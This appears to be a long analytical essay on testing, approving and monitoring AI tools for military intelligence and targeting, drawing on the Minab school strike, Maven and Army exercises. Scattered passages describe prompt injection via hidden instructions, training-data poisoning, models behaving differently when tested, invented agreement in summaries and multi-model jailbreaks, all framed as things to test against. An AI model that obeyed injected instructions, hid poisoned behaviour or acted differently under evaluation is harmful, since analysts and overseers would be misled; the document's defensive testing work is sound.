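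Analysts could also review fewer cases. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their fact-checking task was to let the AI decide when it was confident and send uncertain cases to people, along with its prediction. Suppose 80 of the 100 trucks are among the 300 nominations in which the launcher tool is least confident. Reviewing only those 300 takes 100 hours, and at the same rates the analyst rejects 32 trucks and 11 launchers. Overall accuracy rises to 92.1 percent, higher than when the analyst reviews everything. But 68 trucks get through instead of 60, so the targeting cell, which cares far more about trucks, should still review every nomination. The policy also fails if the tool is confidently wrong, as the Air Force's missile detector was. It suits an imagery cell that is deciding which alerts to open first.

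The claim that "a human reviews every output" is therefore too vague for an assurance case. A testable claim would be that reviewers with 20 minutes and access to signals reports catch at least 55 percent of wrong nominations and reject no more than 5 percent of right ones. After approval, the unit can keep checking the catch rate by seeding the review queue with known errors.

### When the tool checks the analyst

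Supporters of these tools can reply that people make mistakes too, and that a machine can catch them. The Vincennes case supports part of this argument. The machine's answer was correct, but it made no difference because the crew did not accept it.

To test whether the tool's feedback makes analysts more accurate, analysts should judge each case first, and the tool should then flag the cases where it disagrees. The testers count how many wrong answers the analysts correct and how many right answers they change to wrong ones. If analysts get 840 of 1,000 vehicles right, then fix 64 of their 160 errors but change 17 right answers to wrong ones, the total rises to 887. Because any second look may catch mistakes, a third of the cases could go to a second analyst instead of the tool. If the second analyst helps just as much in the same time, the tool has no advantage in accuracy, though it may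 still be cheaper.

People also have to tell good corrections from bad ones. In the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, the AI's advice was wrong about half the time. Among people who had done poorly during practice, those with the least background in AI improved their answers in about half of the changes they made after AI advice, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. This suggests that knowledge of AI can help people use its corrections, although the researchers did not assign that knowledge at random.

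The most convincing test cases would be mistakes the unit's own analysts have made, such as launchers they overlooked and later found in a sharper image. If the developer chose the mistakes, it could pick ones its tool is good at finding.

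## Testing against outdated, false and hostile data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. Planners relied on an old record that still described the school as a naval facility. Nothing in the public reporting suggests that a detector misread an image.

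### How the old record survived

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, as Livingstone notes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). In 2013 both were inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and a football pitch.

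In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged a remark in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times without updating the database, according to an earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Targeting staff reportedly used seven-year-old imagery. But imagery from 2019 should already have shown the fence and the pitch, so its age can't fully explain the mistake.

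The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years late. Under American doctrine, MIDB is still the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, so one wrong entry can put a school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list.

After talks with Iran collapsed, staff had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets in days, The New Indian Express reports. The Minab site went into the Maven Smart System with its old label and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven did in minutes much of the list-building that used to take hours. People still reviewed the site at several stages, but they remained highly confident in the military label. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which had shrunk from ten people to one, did not review it.

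Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

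Cohen, however, reports in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that critical databases did carry warnings that intelligence on some Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The warnings may never have appeared on Maven's screens because the connection between the systems failed, or they may have appeared and people overrode them. A vetting team would need a different test for each failure.

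### Who was at fault

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blames the people who compile target lists. Former officials told him that a closer comparison of satellite images, or simply an internet search, could have exposed the error. Officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) in March also thought human error was a more likely cause than a fault in new technology.

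They are probably right about where the error began, because people wrote the record and failed to correct it. But both articles appeared months before reports emerged that staff had expected Maven to catch such errors. A tool can meet its contract and still make an operation more dangerous if its users stop checking something because they think the tool checks it.

United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon's own findings went to Central Command in April. They were still unpublished in mid-October, and officials intended to hold them until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most details of what went wrong in the targeting process therefore come from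 unnamed officials. Cohen's sources said that only a handful of officers could see the inquiry's interviews, which might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

### Why accuracy tests would miss this

If testers had scored a tool on how it labelled 1,000 Iranian sites, using MIDB as the answer key, they would have marked it correct for calling the school a naval facility. Checking a drafted report claim by claim would also have missed the error, because the cited record supported the claim. A detector would have passed too if it correctly found a building and a wall, though neither shows who uses the building.

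More reviewers would add little protection if they all read the same record, so the panel needs people who can look beyond it:

- An imagery analyst can compare the newest image with the one behind the original label.
- An open-source specialist who reads Persian can search for the site's public traces. The school appeared even in Iranian business listings.
- Whoever maintains the databases knows which ones don't exchange updates.
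- A civilian-harm specialist can ask who lives, works or studies there now.

Asking targeting officers before the test what the tool will warn them about can reveal mistaken expectations. If 12 of 20 officers believe that it checks the age of images and it doesn't, the unit has found a serious fault, regardless of what the contract says. The unit can add the check or correct the belief, then ask the officers again.

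American doctrine already has an optional procedure called target vetting, in which officials check the intelligence behind a target rather than the software. One former official called it "unthinkable" to skip this procedure for the opening day of a war. Central Command did vet targets beforehand, but it remains unclear whether the command used this procedure, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

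### Tracing an output to its oldest input

A record can have several dates, such as an edit last month, a check in 2021 and a source image from 2013. If the screen shows only the date of the last edit, correcting a spelling mistake makes a 13-year-old judgement look new.

To test whether a tool shows how old its information is, analysts can pick 100 outputs at random and trace each by hand to the oldest input that would change the conclusion if it were wrong. For example, they might trace an output to a 2013 label rather than a 1995 map of the hills, because an error in the map usually wouldn't change the conclusion. They then compare that input's date with the date the tool shows. If the tool shows the right date for 60 outputs, the date of the last edit for 30 and no date for 10, users can't judge the age of the information behind 40 of them.

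How old is too old depends partly on how quickly things change. If a site has a chance r of changing its use each year, the chance that it has changed after t years is

1 − (1 − r)^t

If r is 0.5 percent, about five in 1,000 records will be wrong after one year, and about 49 after ten years.

Before the Iran campaign, analysts reportedly updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left many fixed sites unverified (Aydogan, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, 2026). That order makes sense for hitting launchers, whose recorded positions may be wrong within hours. But a missile aimed using an old building record can hit people who have since moved in, which is worse than hitting the empty ground a launcher may have left. The age limit for a record should reflect the harm an outdated record could cause as well as how quickly the site changes.

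It is rarely possible to refresh every record. The United States began updating several thousand old targets in North Korea in 2017, and the critical information alone took more than a year. A useful tool would therefore also rank records by how urgently they need rechecking, and experts can compare its ranking with their own.

### Planting expired and contradictory records

Testers can work on an isolated copy of the database. For example, they could load 200 fictional sites, 50 of them with expired records, and have a targeting cell plan against them at its normal pace.

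| | Expired records | Current records |
|---|---|---|
| Tool warns | 45 | 60 |
| Tool stays silent | 5 | 90 |

The tool catches 90 percent of the expired records, but more than half of its warnings are false, so users learn to dismiss them. If the cell dismisses 20 of the 45 correct warnings, 25 of the 50 expired records get through, including the five that the tool missed. The catch rate would then be 50 percent for the whole process, which a test of the software alone would not show. CNN's account of the bypassed warnings is a good reason to test the whole process and to record who dismissed each warning and why.

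Other test cases should place conflicting facts in separate databases.

| What testers plant | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| "Naval facility" (2013) in the main database, "school" (2019) in a second database that the tool can read | A warning that shows both entries and their dates | "Naval facility", with no warning |
| The same entries, but the tool can't read the second database | "Naval facility, based on 2013 evidence. One database searched." | "No source disagrees" |
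| The 2013 label, copied into three databases | One source, from 2013 | Three confirmations |
| The 2013 label and a recent image that supports it | The label with both dates, and no warning | A warning anyway |

The second row comes closest to Minab. Software can't report a note that it can't reach, but it can list where it searched. A language model may also write that "multiple sources confirm" a label when one source contradicts it, which is worse than saying nothing because it removes the reader's reason to look further.

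Testers should therefore count silence and invented agreement separately. Suppose version 1 of a tool warns in 70 of 100 contradictory cases and stays silent in 30. Version 2 warns in 80, stays silent in five and invents agreement in 15. Version 2 has 25 fewer silences but 15 more invented agreements, so version 1 is the better choice if an invented agreement does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a silence.

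Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag what reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have caught some anomalies, but nobody can calculate a catch rate without knowing how many they missed. Testers should also plant errors unlike the one behind that strike, because the developers have probably made sure the functions catch that kind.

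Some targeting experts suggest an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps. That might have saved the school, but an enemy could list a barracks as a school on those sites. A mismatch should therefore send the case to an analyst rather than settle it automatically.

### Testing for deliberate deception

Deception can target what a sensor detects, what people report, or the software itself. Adversaries use decoys to cause false alarms and camouflage to cause missed detections. Planted reports put false claims into the documents that a tool summarises. Someone who alters training data can change what a model learns before anyone tests it. A language model receives the user's request and any accompanying document together as text, so it may treat instructions hidden in the document as commands.

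Little published evidence shows how well tools resist these methods. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested AI agents for open-source intelligence only under benign conditions. The risks they describe include false entries in a stored network of facts and misinformation spreading through the online communities that investigators use, but none of the papers proposing a system had tested it against the risk that applied to it.

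This testing needs both discipline experts, who know what a particular enemy would plausibly try, and security testers, who know how false data could reach the software.

| Deception | Discipline expert | Security tester | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys and camouflage | Imagery analyst chooses fakes that the enemy could afford and move | Checks whether image changes too small for people to notice alter the label | Detection and false-alarm rates stay within the limits set beforehand |
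| Planted reports | Human intelligence officer writes believable false reports | Finds out which feeds an outsider could write to | The draft attributes the claim and doesn't count copies as confirmation |
| Altered training data | Analysts relabel a sample without seeing the old labels | Compares files with protected originals and checks who could change them | The team can explain every difference |
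| Hidden instructions | All-source analyst judges whether a changed summary would mislead a reader | Puts harmless instructions into test documents on an isolated system | The summary reports the document's facts and ignores its commands |

Ordinary accuracy tests are especially likely to miss altered training data, since a model may behave normally except on the few inputs the attacker cares about. If someone has changed 0.5 percent of the labels at random, relabelling 600 items gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered label. But an attacker is more likely to change the labels of one kind of vehicle, so analysts should draw a separate sample for each kind that matters.

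The harm from hidden instructions depends on what the model is allowed to do. A summariser that obeys one may omit a caveat, while an agent may also open other files or send a message. Security testers should therefore check the model's permissions as well as the text, and assume that some instructions will get through.

The people using the tool shouldn't know which items are false. Most items should be genuine, because a tool that flagged everything as false would score well on a test made up mostly of false items. A referee who knows the answers can record, for each deception, whether it fooled the tool, whether the tool gave a warning, whether an analyst noticed and whether the decision changed. Suppose the launcher tool finds 90 of 100 launchers in the open but only 55 of the same launchers under netting, and flags 40 of 50 decoys. Averaging these results would hide the tool's separate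 weaknesses against netting and decoys. The team should also give analysts the same images without the tool. If they find only 50 of the covered launchers and fall for 45 decoys, the tool still does better than they do, even though it is easy to fool.

An enemy can try repeatedly to deceive a tool and keep whatever works. A deception that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Three hundred random trials without an error don't show that the error rate under attack is below 1 percent, because an enemy doesn't choose inputs at random. The team should report its results for each kind of deception, starting with the most damaging success, and state how much time and access the testers had.

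### Can analysts spot generated images?

In December 2025, after a minor earthquake, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, England. Network Rail stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, delaying 32 services. Kamali and colleagues open their study of training for intelligence analysts with this case.

The 32 analysts each judged 40 images before the half-hour training and 40 after it, drawn from a pool of 47 real photographs and 50 generated images, nearly all in matched pairs. The training covered impossible anatomy, waxy textures, garbled text, inconsistent shadows and implausible settings. The overall gain was 9 percentage points. The gain was 14.2 points for real photographs (95 percent interval 0.7 to 27.7) and 4 points for generated images (−5.8 to 13.8), and the latter result is compatible with no effect.

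These figures seem to rest on an error in the analysis. Half of the analysts began with image set A and half with set B. The study's regression results imply these scores:

| Order | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, then set B | 72% | 73% | 1 point |
| Set B, then set A | 68% | 78% | 10 points |

The reported 9 points is the difference between the two groups' gains. Both groups had the training, so subtracting one gain from the other cancels the effect of the training and mostly measures how much easier set A was than set B. Accuracy on the same images rose from 72 to 78 percent for set A and from 68 to 73 percent for set B, an average gain of about 5.5 points. The same calculation gives about 3 points for real photographs and 8 for generated images, which reverses the published pattern. The reported gain of 40 points on portraits has the same problem.

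The analysts do seem to have become better at telling the two kinds of image apart (p = 0.003), according to a separate analysis in the study that averages the two orders. Some of that improvement may come from practice, because no group judged a second set without being trained. Nobody tested the analysts again days or weeks later. They averaged 27 seconds an image. The pictures showed people and came from 2024 image generators, so the results may not hold for newer generators or for satellite images.

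Half the images in the study were fake, but analysts will usually see a smaller share at work. After the training, analysts recognised about 85 percent of the generated images but still called about a third of the real photographs fake. At those rates, analysts checking 1,000 images, 50 of them fake, would flag about 43 fakes and more than 300 real photographs. Kamali and colleagues cite tests in which the leading open-source automated detectors scored between 0.41 and 0.77 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and detection rate, and note that cropping or compressing an image makes detectors less accurate. A flag from either an analyst or a detector is therefore a reason to trace the image to its first appearance and ask for the original file.

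## Running trials and deciding whether to approve

In the tests described so far, testers chose the cases and usually knew the answers. Trials bring the launcher tool closer to real work in four stages. The first is a laboratory test. The second is shadow running, in which the tool runs on live data but decision-makers don't see its output. In the third, an exercise, crews use the tool in a fictional operation. In the fourth, limited live use, a few people use it for real work.

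| Stage | New failures it can reveal | When it ends | How to keep output out of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Wrong answers on known cases | Each service's result falls inside or outside limits set beforehand | Run the tool on a machine with no link to operational networks |
| Shadow running | Too many false alarms at the real base rate, late images, missing feeds | The tool has processed a set number of confirmed launchers and one very busy day | Send output to a log that only the evaluators can open |
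| Exercise | Misread alerts, lost caveats, crews who stop checking | Crews catch, or fail to catch, an agreed share of planted errors | Use a separate network and delete the fictional targets afterwards |
| Limited live use | Reliance that grows over weeks, unapproved uses, an enemy who adapts | A fixed date arrives, or a stop condition occurs first | Give access to named users only, and mark every alert they forward as trial output |

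The Department of Defense guidebook on AI testing favours a continuous "campaign of learning" over a series of separate events. That suits software that changes often, and testing can still proceed in stages if the team can return to an earlier one. For example, if the tool misses objects in fog during limited live use, the team can return to the laboratory with foggy images while analysts keep using the tool in clear weather. But each move forward needs separate approval, because errors do more harm at each later stage.

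### Shadow running

Suppose the imagery cell runs the tool in shadow for 30 days on 5,000 ordinary images of the border district. The evaluators receive about 36 alerts a day, of which three are correct. That is 11 false alarms for every launcher found, and the assurance case allowed only one. The ratio is higher because launchers are much rarer in the district than in the laboratory images.

The analysts' normal work provides a partial answer key for live data, which otherwise has none. Suppose sharper images confirm that 90 of the tool's alerts are launchers, and that the analysts, working without the tool, found 60 launchers. If 54 of those 60 are also among the tool's 90, the tool seems to find 90 percent of launchers, which puts the total at about 100. Together the tool and the analysts found 96, so both missed about four. This estimate assumes that launchers that are hard for analysts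 to find are no harder than others for the tool. Netting hides launchers from both, so the true number missed is probably higher.

Leaks endanger operations and also spoil this comparison. An analyst who glimpses the tool's yellow box may report a launcher they would otherwise have missed, and the evaluators will credit the find to unaided work. If each alert has a reference number, the evaluators can search briefings and chat messages for it. They can also look for analysts who repeatedly report launchers a few minutes after the tool flags them. Planting a fictional launcher in the log would catch leaks too, but somebody might act on it.

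The evaluators also need a rule for emergencies. If an alert shows a launcher preparing to fire at friendly troops, they shouldn't withhold it to keep the trial clean. The unit can name a duty officer who may release an alert once an analyst has confirmed it from the image, and the evaluators then leave that case out of the comparison. If this happens every few days, the trial has become limited live use, and the unit should apply that stage's safeguards.

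### What two Army exercise series have measured

An exercise can show what people do with an alert, which shadow running can't. The organisers also know where the fictional targets are, so they can score every output. Little of this information reaches the public, as two series of US Army exercises show.

The 18th Airborne Corps began Scarlet Dragon in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in its headquarters basement and now runs it three times a year. Soldiers, airmen, Marines and companies took part at Fort Bragg in December 2025. An artillery brigade practised loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while receiving targeting data through the Maven Smart System, and helicopter crews, radar operators and air-defence teams shared drone tracks. The Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* describes what the units tried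 but gives no accuracy, error or workload figures. It quotes one participant, Chief Warrant Officer Sean Benson, who says Scarlet Dragon is "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". This lets units try out ideas freely, but without a pass mark they have no basis for counting any result as a failure.

The build-up to the September 2026 exercise was more orderly. *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners* (Hocson, 2026) reports that more than 50 companies attended a planning conference in August and that soldiers tried individual drone-detecting sensors against representative drones. The exercise ran from 8 to 17 September (Biesecker, *Scarlet Dragon 26.3*). Testing sensors one at a time helps evaluators tell later whether a drone was missed because a sensor failed to detect it or because the detection was lost when several systems shared data. Hocson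 gives no detection rates, although the corps measured accuracy in its earlier evaluations of Maven.

Dynamic Front is larger and more international. Stars and Stripes' *NATO artillery exercise tests cross-border “kill chain” across Europe* (2026) reports that 23 NATO allies took part in early 2026, across five countries and nine training areas. Dagens, a news site, reports nearly 2,000 American troops and almost 4,000 allied personnel. In a briefing transcribed by Wright (2026), *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter*, officers told reporters that participants linked six national networks in one-sixth of the time earlier exercises needed. The officers credited months of rehearsal, so the result is evidence about networking and practice, not about AI.

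The AI at Dynamic Front was an in-house system for turning sensor data into targets. Colonel Jeff Pickler, whose task force is developing it, said it was still in beta. Defense Daily reports that the Army's developmental systems gathered and assessed information on thousands of simulated threats and targets a day. The Army says it needs such software because it wants to handle at least 1,500 targets a day, which Pickler called "beyond the human scope". But the workload that seems to make automation unavoidable is partly the Army's own choice. Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026) reports that Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who commands the headquarters running the exercise, chose that number to achieve dominance rather than match an enemy.

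The briefing gave no figures for missed targets, false targets or the time people spent checking. Carpenter also said the command doesn't experiment during Dynamic Front. It does so in a separate series, Arcane Thunder, which ran in April 2026 in Germany, Poland and the United States. Multi-Domain Command – Europe's *Arcane Thunder 26 Press Release* (2026) promises experiments with "cutting-edge technology and techniques" but doesn't say what the experiments would measure.

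The Army plans to merge the two series in 2027, and Pickler wants many of the system's processes to be fully automated by then. A merged exercise would have to both rehearse a defence plan and find out where the software fails. People who want a rehearsal to go well will work around a failure, so evaluators should record every workaround as a test result. Exercises can expose bad output when organisers look for it. *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, published by The War Zone, reports that the Air Force's DASH trials did this.

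### What 90 to 95 percent agreement would mean

Pickler did give one goal for the Army's system. Its results on 100 "target sets" should match those of a room of analysts about 90 to 95 percent of the time. Wright's transcript shows that this is a goal and not a result. The transcript includes no definition of a match, which could mean the same location, the same label or the same decision to attack.

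Suppose ten of the 100 target sets are based on outdated records, like the one that still described the school in Minab as a naval facility. The analysts and the AI both treat the records as accurate.

| | Analysts and AI agree | Analysts and AI disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Current record | 85 (both right) | 5 (AI wrong) |
| Outdated record | 10 (both wrong) | 0 |

Agreement is 95 percent, the top of the Army's range, but the AI is right only 85 percent of the time. A reviewer who studied only the five disagreements would miss all ten outdated records. If a new version recognised those ten and otherwise worked as before, its accuracy would rise to 95 percent, but it would fail the test because its agreement with the analysts would fall to 85 percent.

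The same thing happens even with good records if the analysts make mistakes. If they are right 84 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, a perfect tool would agree with them only 84 percent of the time. A tool that agreed with them 90 percent of the time could be from 74 to 94 percent accurate, depending on who was right when they disagreed. One hundred target sets are also too few to measure agreement precisely, because 92 matches would be compatible with a true agreement rate from about 85 to 96 percent.

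A sudden fall in agreement between the AI and analysts is a simple warning that something has changed, and a high rate suggests that the AI could take over routine work without lowering the existing standard. But even at the Army's target, 75 to 150 of every 1,500 daily results would differ from what analysts would have concluded. In a war, nobody would know which ones, because the Army wants the system so that a room of analysts doesn't have to work through every target. In an exercise, the organisers could plant outdated records and score both the analysts and the AI against the exercise script.

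### Limited live use

*Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, recommends deploying AI decision tools to command centres during real operations, so that users gain experience and engineers get feedback. Real operations provide evidence that no exercise can, such as how a real enemy reacts, but people near a wrongly chosen target could be killed. The paper's case studies concern ammunition resupply and planning daily air missions. A resupply error can also kill people, but it usually leaves more time for someone to notice, so resupply is a better place to begin than target nomination.

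Limited live use of the launcher tool could involve one shift of the imagery cell for 30 days. The shift might use the tool on 15 randomly chosen days and search by eye on the other 15. The evaluators would compare how quickly confirmed warnings reached the air-defence battery with and without the tool, because a good detection rate doesn't guarantee a useful warning. The think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. If launchers usually leave a site within 40 minutes and images arrive after two hours, a tool that finds 90 percent of the launchers in those images will still rarely help the battery.

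The trial plan should set stop conditions before anyone has a reason to argue about them. The imagery cell might stop the trial if one of its alerts enters the targeting queue, or if analysts report more than one launcher without opening the image.

### When results stop predicting behaviour in the field

A trial result is a good guide only while the tool, data, users and enemy resemble those in the trial. A cell that coped with 36 alerts a day may not cope with 400. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently than in real use.

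Predicting field performance from trials is much harder for AI agents than for detectors. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised to test it rigorously. Richard and colleagues examined the basis for such promises in an August 2026 review. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight underlying assumptions, which they sorted into four groups.

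| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Two orders may each move one unit, but one moves a repair team and the other leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses its sources as it works |
| Specifiability | The connected systems and tools stay the same | New tools and further agents can join after certification |
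| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so a small early difference can change everything after it |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour without a new version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent may reorder priorities, for good or bad reasons |
| Composability | Parts that work alone will work together | Supply and strike plans may each be sound but assume different timetables |
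| Supervisability | An operator has the understanding, authority and time to step in | The agent's pace sets the operator's workload |

The launcher detector fits most of these assumptions because it takes in one image, returns boxes and stores nothing between images. An agent might instead search for launchers by choosing which images and intercepts to open. If it has a 95 percent chance of repeating its choice at each of ten steps, a second run on the same data will follow the same path only about 60 percent of the time. Testers would need to run each case many times and examine the path as well as the answer.

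An agent's memory causes a less visible problem. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of the sea around a naval task group. At each change of watch, the incoming officer inherits a mix of the agent's observations and inferences. The software version hasn't changed, so nothing prompts a new test, even though the agent's memory has changed its behavior since testers certified it. Wiping the memory would restore the tested system but remove the reason for having the agent. As one option, they discuss keeping a frozen copy of the certified agent, replaying some of the live inputs through it, and measuring how far its answers differ from those of the agent in service.

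Combining models can also create faults that neither has alone. The review cites an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models, although attacks on either model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. It also cites a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so one such design could outperform another in a single exercise by luck.

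This is a strong case for caution, although the review included no trials and classified programmes may have better methods than the public documents describe. Richard and colleagues also leave supervisability largely unassessed, because judging it requires experiments with human operators, which were outside the scope of their review.

### Four possible decisions

The responsible authority can approve the tool, approve it with limits, ask for another test or refuse it. Full approval suits a tool that has met every claim for the stated use. Limits make sense when the tool fails only in a part of the use that the unit can exclude, such as night images. Preferably, software should enforce the limits, because a rule in a manual is easy to ignore under pressure. Mitchell reports an Army adviser's view that target recognition works and automated analysis doesn't, which is a reason to decide on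 each task separately, since a tool's detector might pass while its report-writing function fails.

Another test is justified when a specific result would change the decision. The order for that test should state the question, the number of cases and the pass mark. Otherwise, evaluators can keep testing until the tool passes. If a tool that should fail has a 20 percent chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 49 percent chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

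A refusal needs written reasons too, so that another unit doesn't adopt the tool a month later without knowing what went wrong.

### A one-page decision

Here is how a joint commander might decide on the launcher tool after the laboratory test, shadow running and an exercise. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Launcher tool, version 3, alert threshold 0.50 |
| Laboratory results | Found 114 of 120 launchers in the army's satellite images, 54 of 60 in the air force's aircraft images and 6 of 20 in the navy's drone images |
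| Shadow running | 36 alerts a day from the border district, three of them correct |
| Army imagery cell | **Approve with limits**, to show analysts where to look |
| Air force | **Repeat the test** once, on 3,000 empty sections of mountain images. Pass mark: no more than 45 false alarms |
| Navy | **Refuse.** The tool missed 14 of 20 launchers |
| Targeting cell | **Refuse.** About 8 percent of alerts were correct, and nominations require 95 percent |
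| Limits | Two named satellites, daylight, summer, the border district, qualified analysts. The software blocks alerts from the targeting queue |
| Changed requirement | The assurance case allowed one false alarm per launcher found. The new minimum is that 5 percent of alerts are correct |
| Dissent | Air force strike planner: "Analysts' reports will carry alerts into the targeting queue anyway. In the exercise, four of 50 nominations rested on one alerted image." |
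| Reply | Reports must name the alert that prompted them. Two nominations that rest on one alerted image will suspend the approval |
| Expiry | 31 August, or earlier if the version, a satellite or the forces present change |
| Owner | Head of the imagery cell, who reports any breach to the commander |

The air force's 60 images all contained launchers, so although its 90 percent looks good enough to approve, nobody knows how often the tool raises false alarms over empty mountains.

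The changed requirement deserves the most suspicion because the commander relaxed it after seeing the results. The reasons are fair, since checking 36 alerts takes about six minutes a day, and raising the threshold to 0.95 would meet the old limit but miss 60 of every 100 launchers. But almost any tool could pass if its requirements were relaxed after the trial, so the page records both the old and new limits, and the commander signs for the change instead of the testers or the vendor.

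The strike planner lost the argument but turned a general worry into a count that can show the worry was justified. The expiry date is useful because the approval lapses unless the people who want to keep the tool show that it still works. Richard and colleagues recommend expiry conditions with a named owner for risks that tests can't resolve.

### Vetoes or one decision-maker

Some experts on the panel might prefer to let any discipline veto a tool. Vetoes stop a commander in a hurry from overriding the only person who understands a fault. Suppose six disciplines vote independently, and each has a 30 percent chance of spotting a serious fault. A faulty tool would be approved only 12 percent of the time. But if each discipline also wrongly rejects a sound tool 10 percent of the time, a sound tool would be approved only 53 percent of the time. Vetoes also let a signals analyst block a tool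 over a question about shadows in imagery, which is outside the analyst's field, and leave nobody answerable for the harm of going without the tool.

A single decision-maker can hear the same six opinions and ask what each objection rests on. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing describes this arrangement for some acquisition programmes, with one official deciding after an office outside the programme has independently analysed the test data. The arrangement is vulnerable to pressure because the official who approves a tool may also want it soonest. CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Iran strikes shows that advice can be overridden for "expediency".

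A single decision-maker with two restraints seems the better choice. First, a lawyer's finding that a use is unlawful should be binding. Second, an expert who shows that the tool failed to meet a limit in their own discipline should be able to hold up that use until the decision-maker either restricts the use to avoid the failure or signs a written change to the limit that includes the expert's objection.

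## Watching approved tools and withdrawing them

The launcher tool's approval expires on 31 August, but the tool could become unreliable much sooner. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use because the data change, adversaries adapt or the setting shifts. Testers call this change in performance "drift".

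### What to retest after a change

The table gives a retest rule for each of six kinds of change. The rules assume that the unit has kept 200 cases with known answers, including examples of every kind of error the tool has made.

| Change | Example | Retest | Who must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or setting | Someone tells the drafting model to keep reports under 50 words | The 200 cases, five runs each | Head of the imagery cell, everyone who reads the drafts |
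| Data feed | A satellite's operator compresses images more heavily | The 200 cases at the new compression, plus 100 new images | Imagery analysts, whoever maintains the feed |
| Users | A reserve unit takes over the night shift | Seeded errors, reviewed by the new users at their normal pace | The reserve unit's commander and trainers |
| Model | Version 4 replaces version 3 | The 200 cases, a new independent sample and a week of shadow running | The commander who approved the tool, every unit that uses it |
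| Enemy behaviour | Crews start parking launchers in quarries | New cases chosen by imagery and signals analysts | Every unit that faces the same enemy |
| Use | The force-assessment team wants to count launchers | A new intended-use statement and a full new panel | The commander, a lawyer, the force-assessment team |

Vendors usually announce new models, but a changed prompt or an agent's growing memory can alter a tool's behaviour without notice. The unit can therefore run the 200 cases every night and compare the answers with the previous night's. A language model's wording varies between runs anyway, so the unit should look for differences larger than those it saw in testing.

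An update can raise a tool's overall score while breaking things that used to work. If version 3 gets 180 of 200 test cases right and version 4 gets 184, the update may have fixed 13 cases and broken nine, and all nine could be launchers parked under bridges. The Ministry of Defence requires tests of existing as well as new behaviour after an update, partly to rule out catastrophic forgetting, in which a retrained model loses an ability it had. The National Academies also want testers to try a retrained model under both old and new conditions. To make that possible, someone has to record the sensor data from the day the tool failed and send it back to the developers in a usable form.

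The 200 cases can't reveal a new enemy habit, because they all predate it. The Department of Defense describes one way to spot drift without an answer key, which is to compare recent inputs with the training and test data. If 10 percent of the test images were cloudy and 40 percent of this week's are, the test results are a poor guide to this week's performance. But this comparison would miss the arrival of a coalition partner with the same vehicles as the enemy, because the images would look the same as before.

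If every small change required a full retest, people would be tempted to make changes without reporting them. Richard and colleagues mention change control plans, which authorise a limited range of modifications in advance. The commander could let the imagery cell move the alert threshold between 0.50 and 0.80, but require a test before anyone lowers it to 0.20, where the tool raises five times as many false alarms. The British directive requires proof of continued performance after "substantive" modifications and gives new processors and operating systems as examples, so a unit still needs its own list of changes that count.

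Monitoring and withdrawing approved tools takes people and money. The Department of Defense warns that AI programmes must keep test teams and equipment that other programmes might give up once a system is in service.

### A daily audit and its alarm

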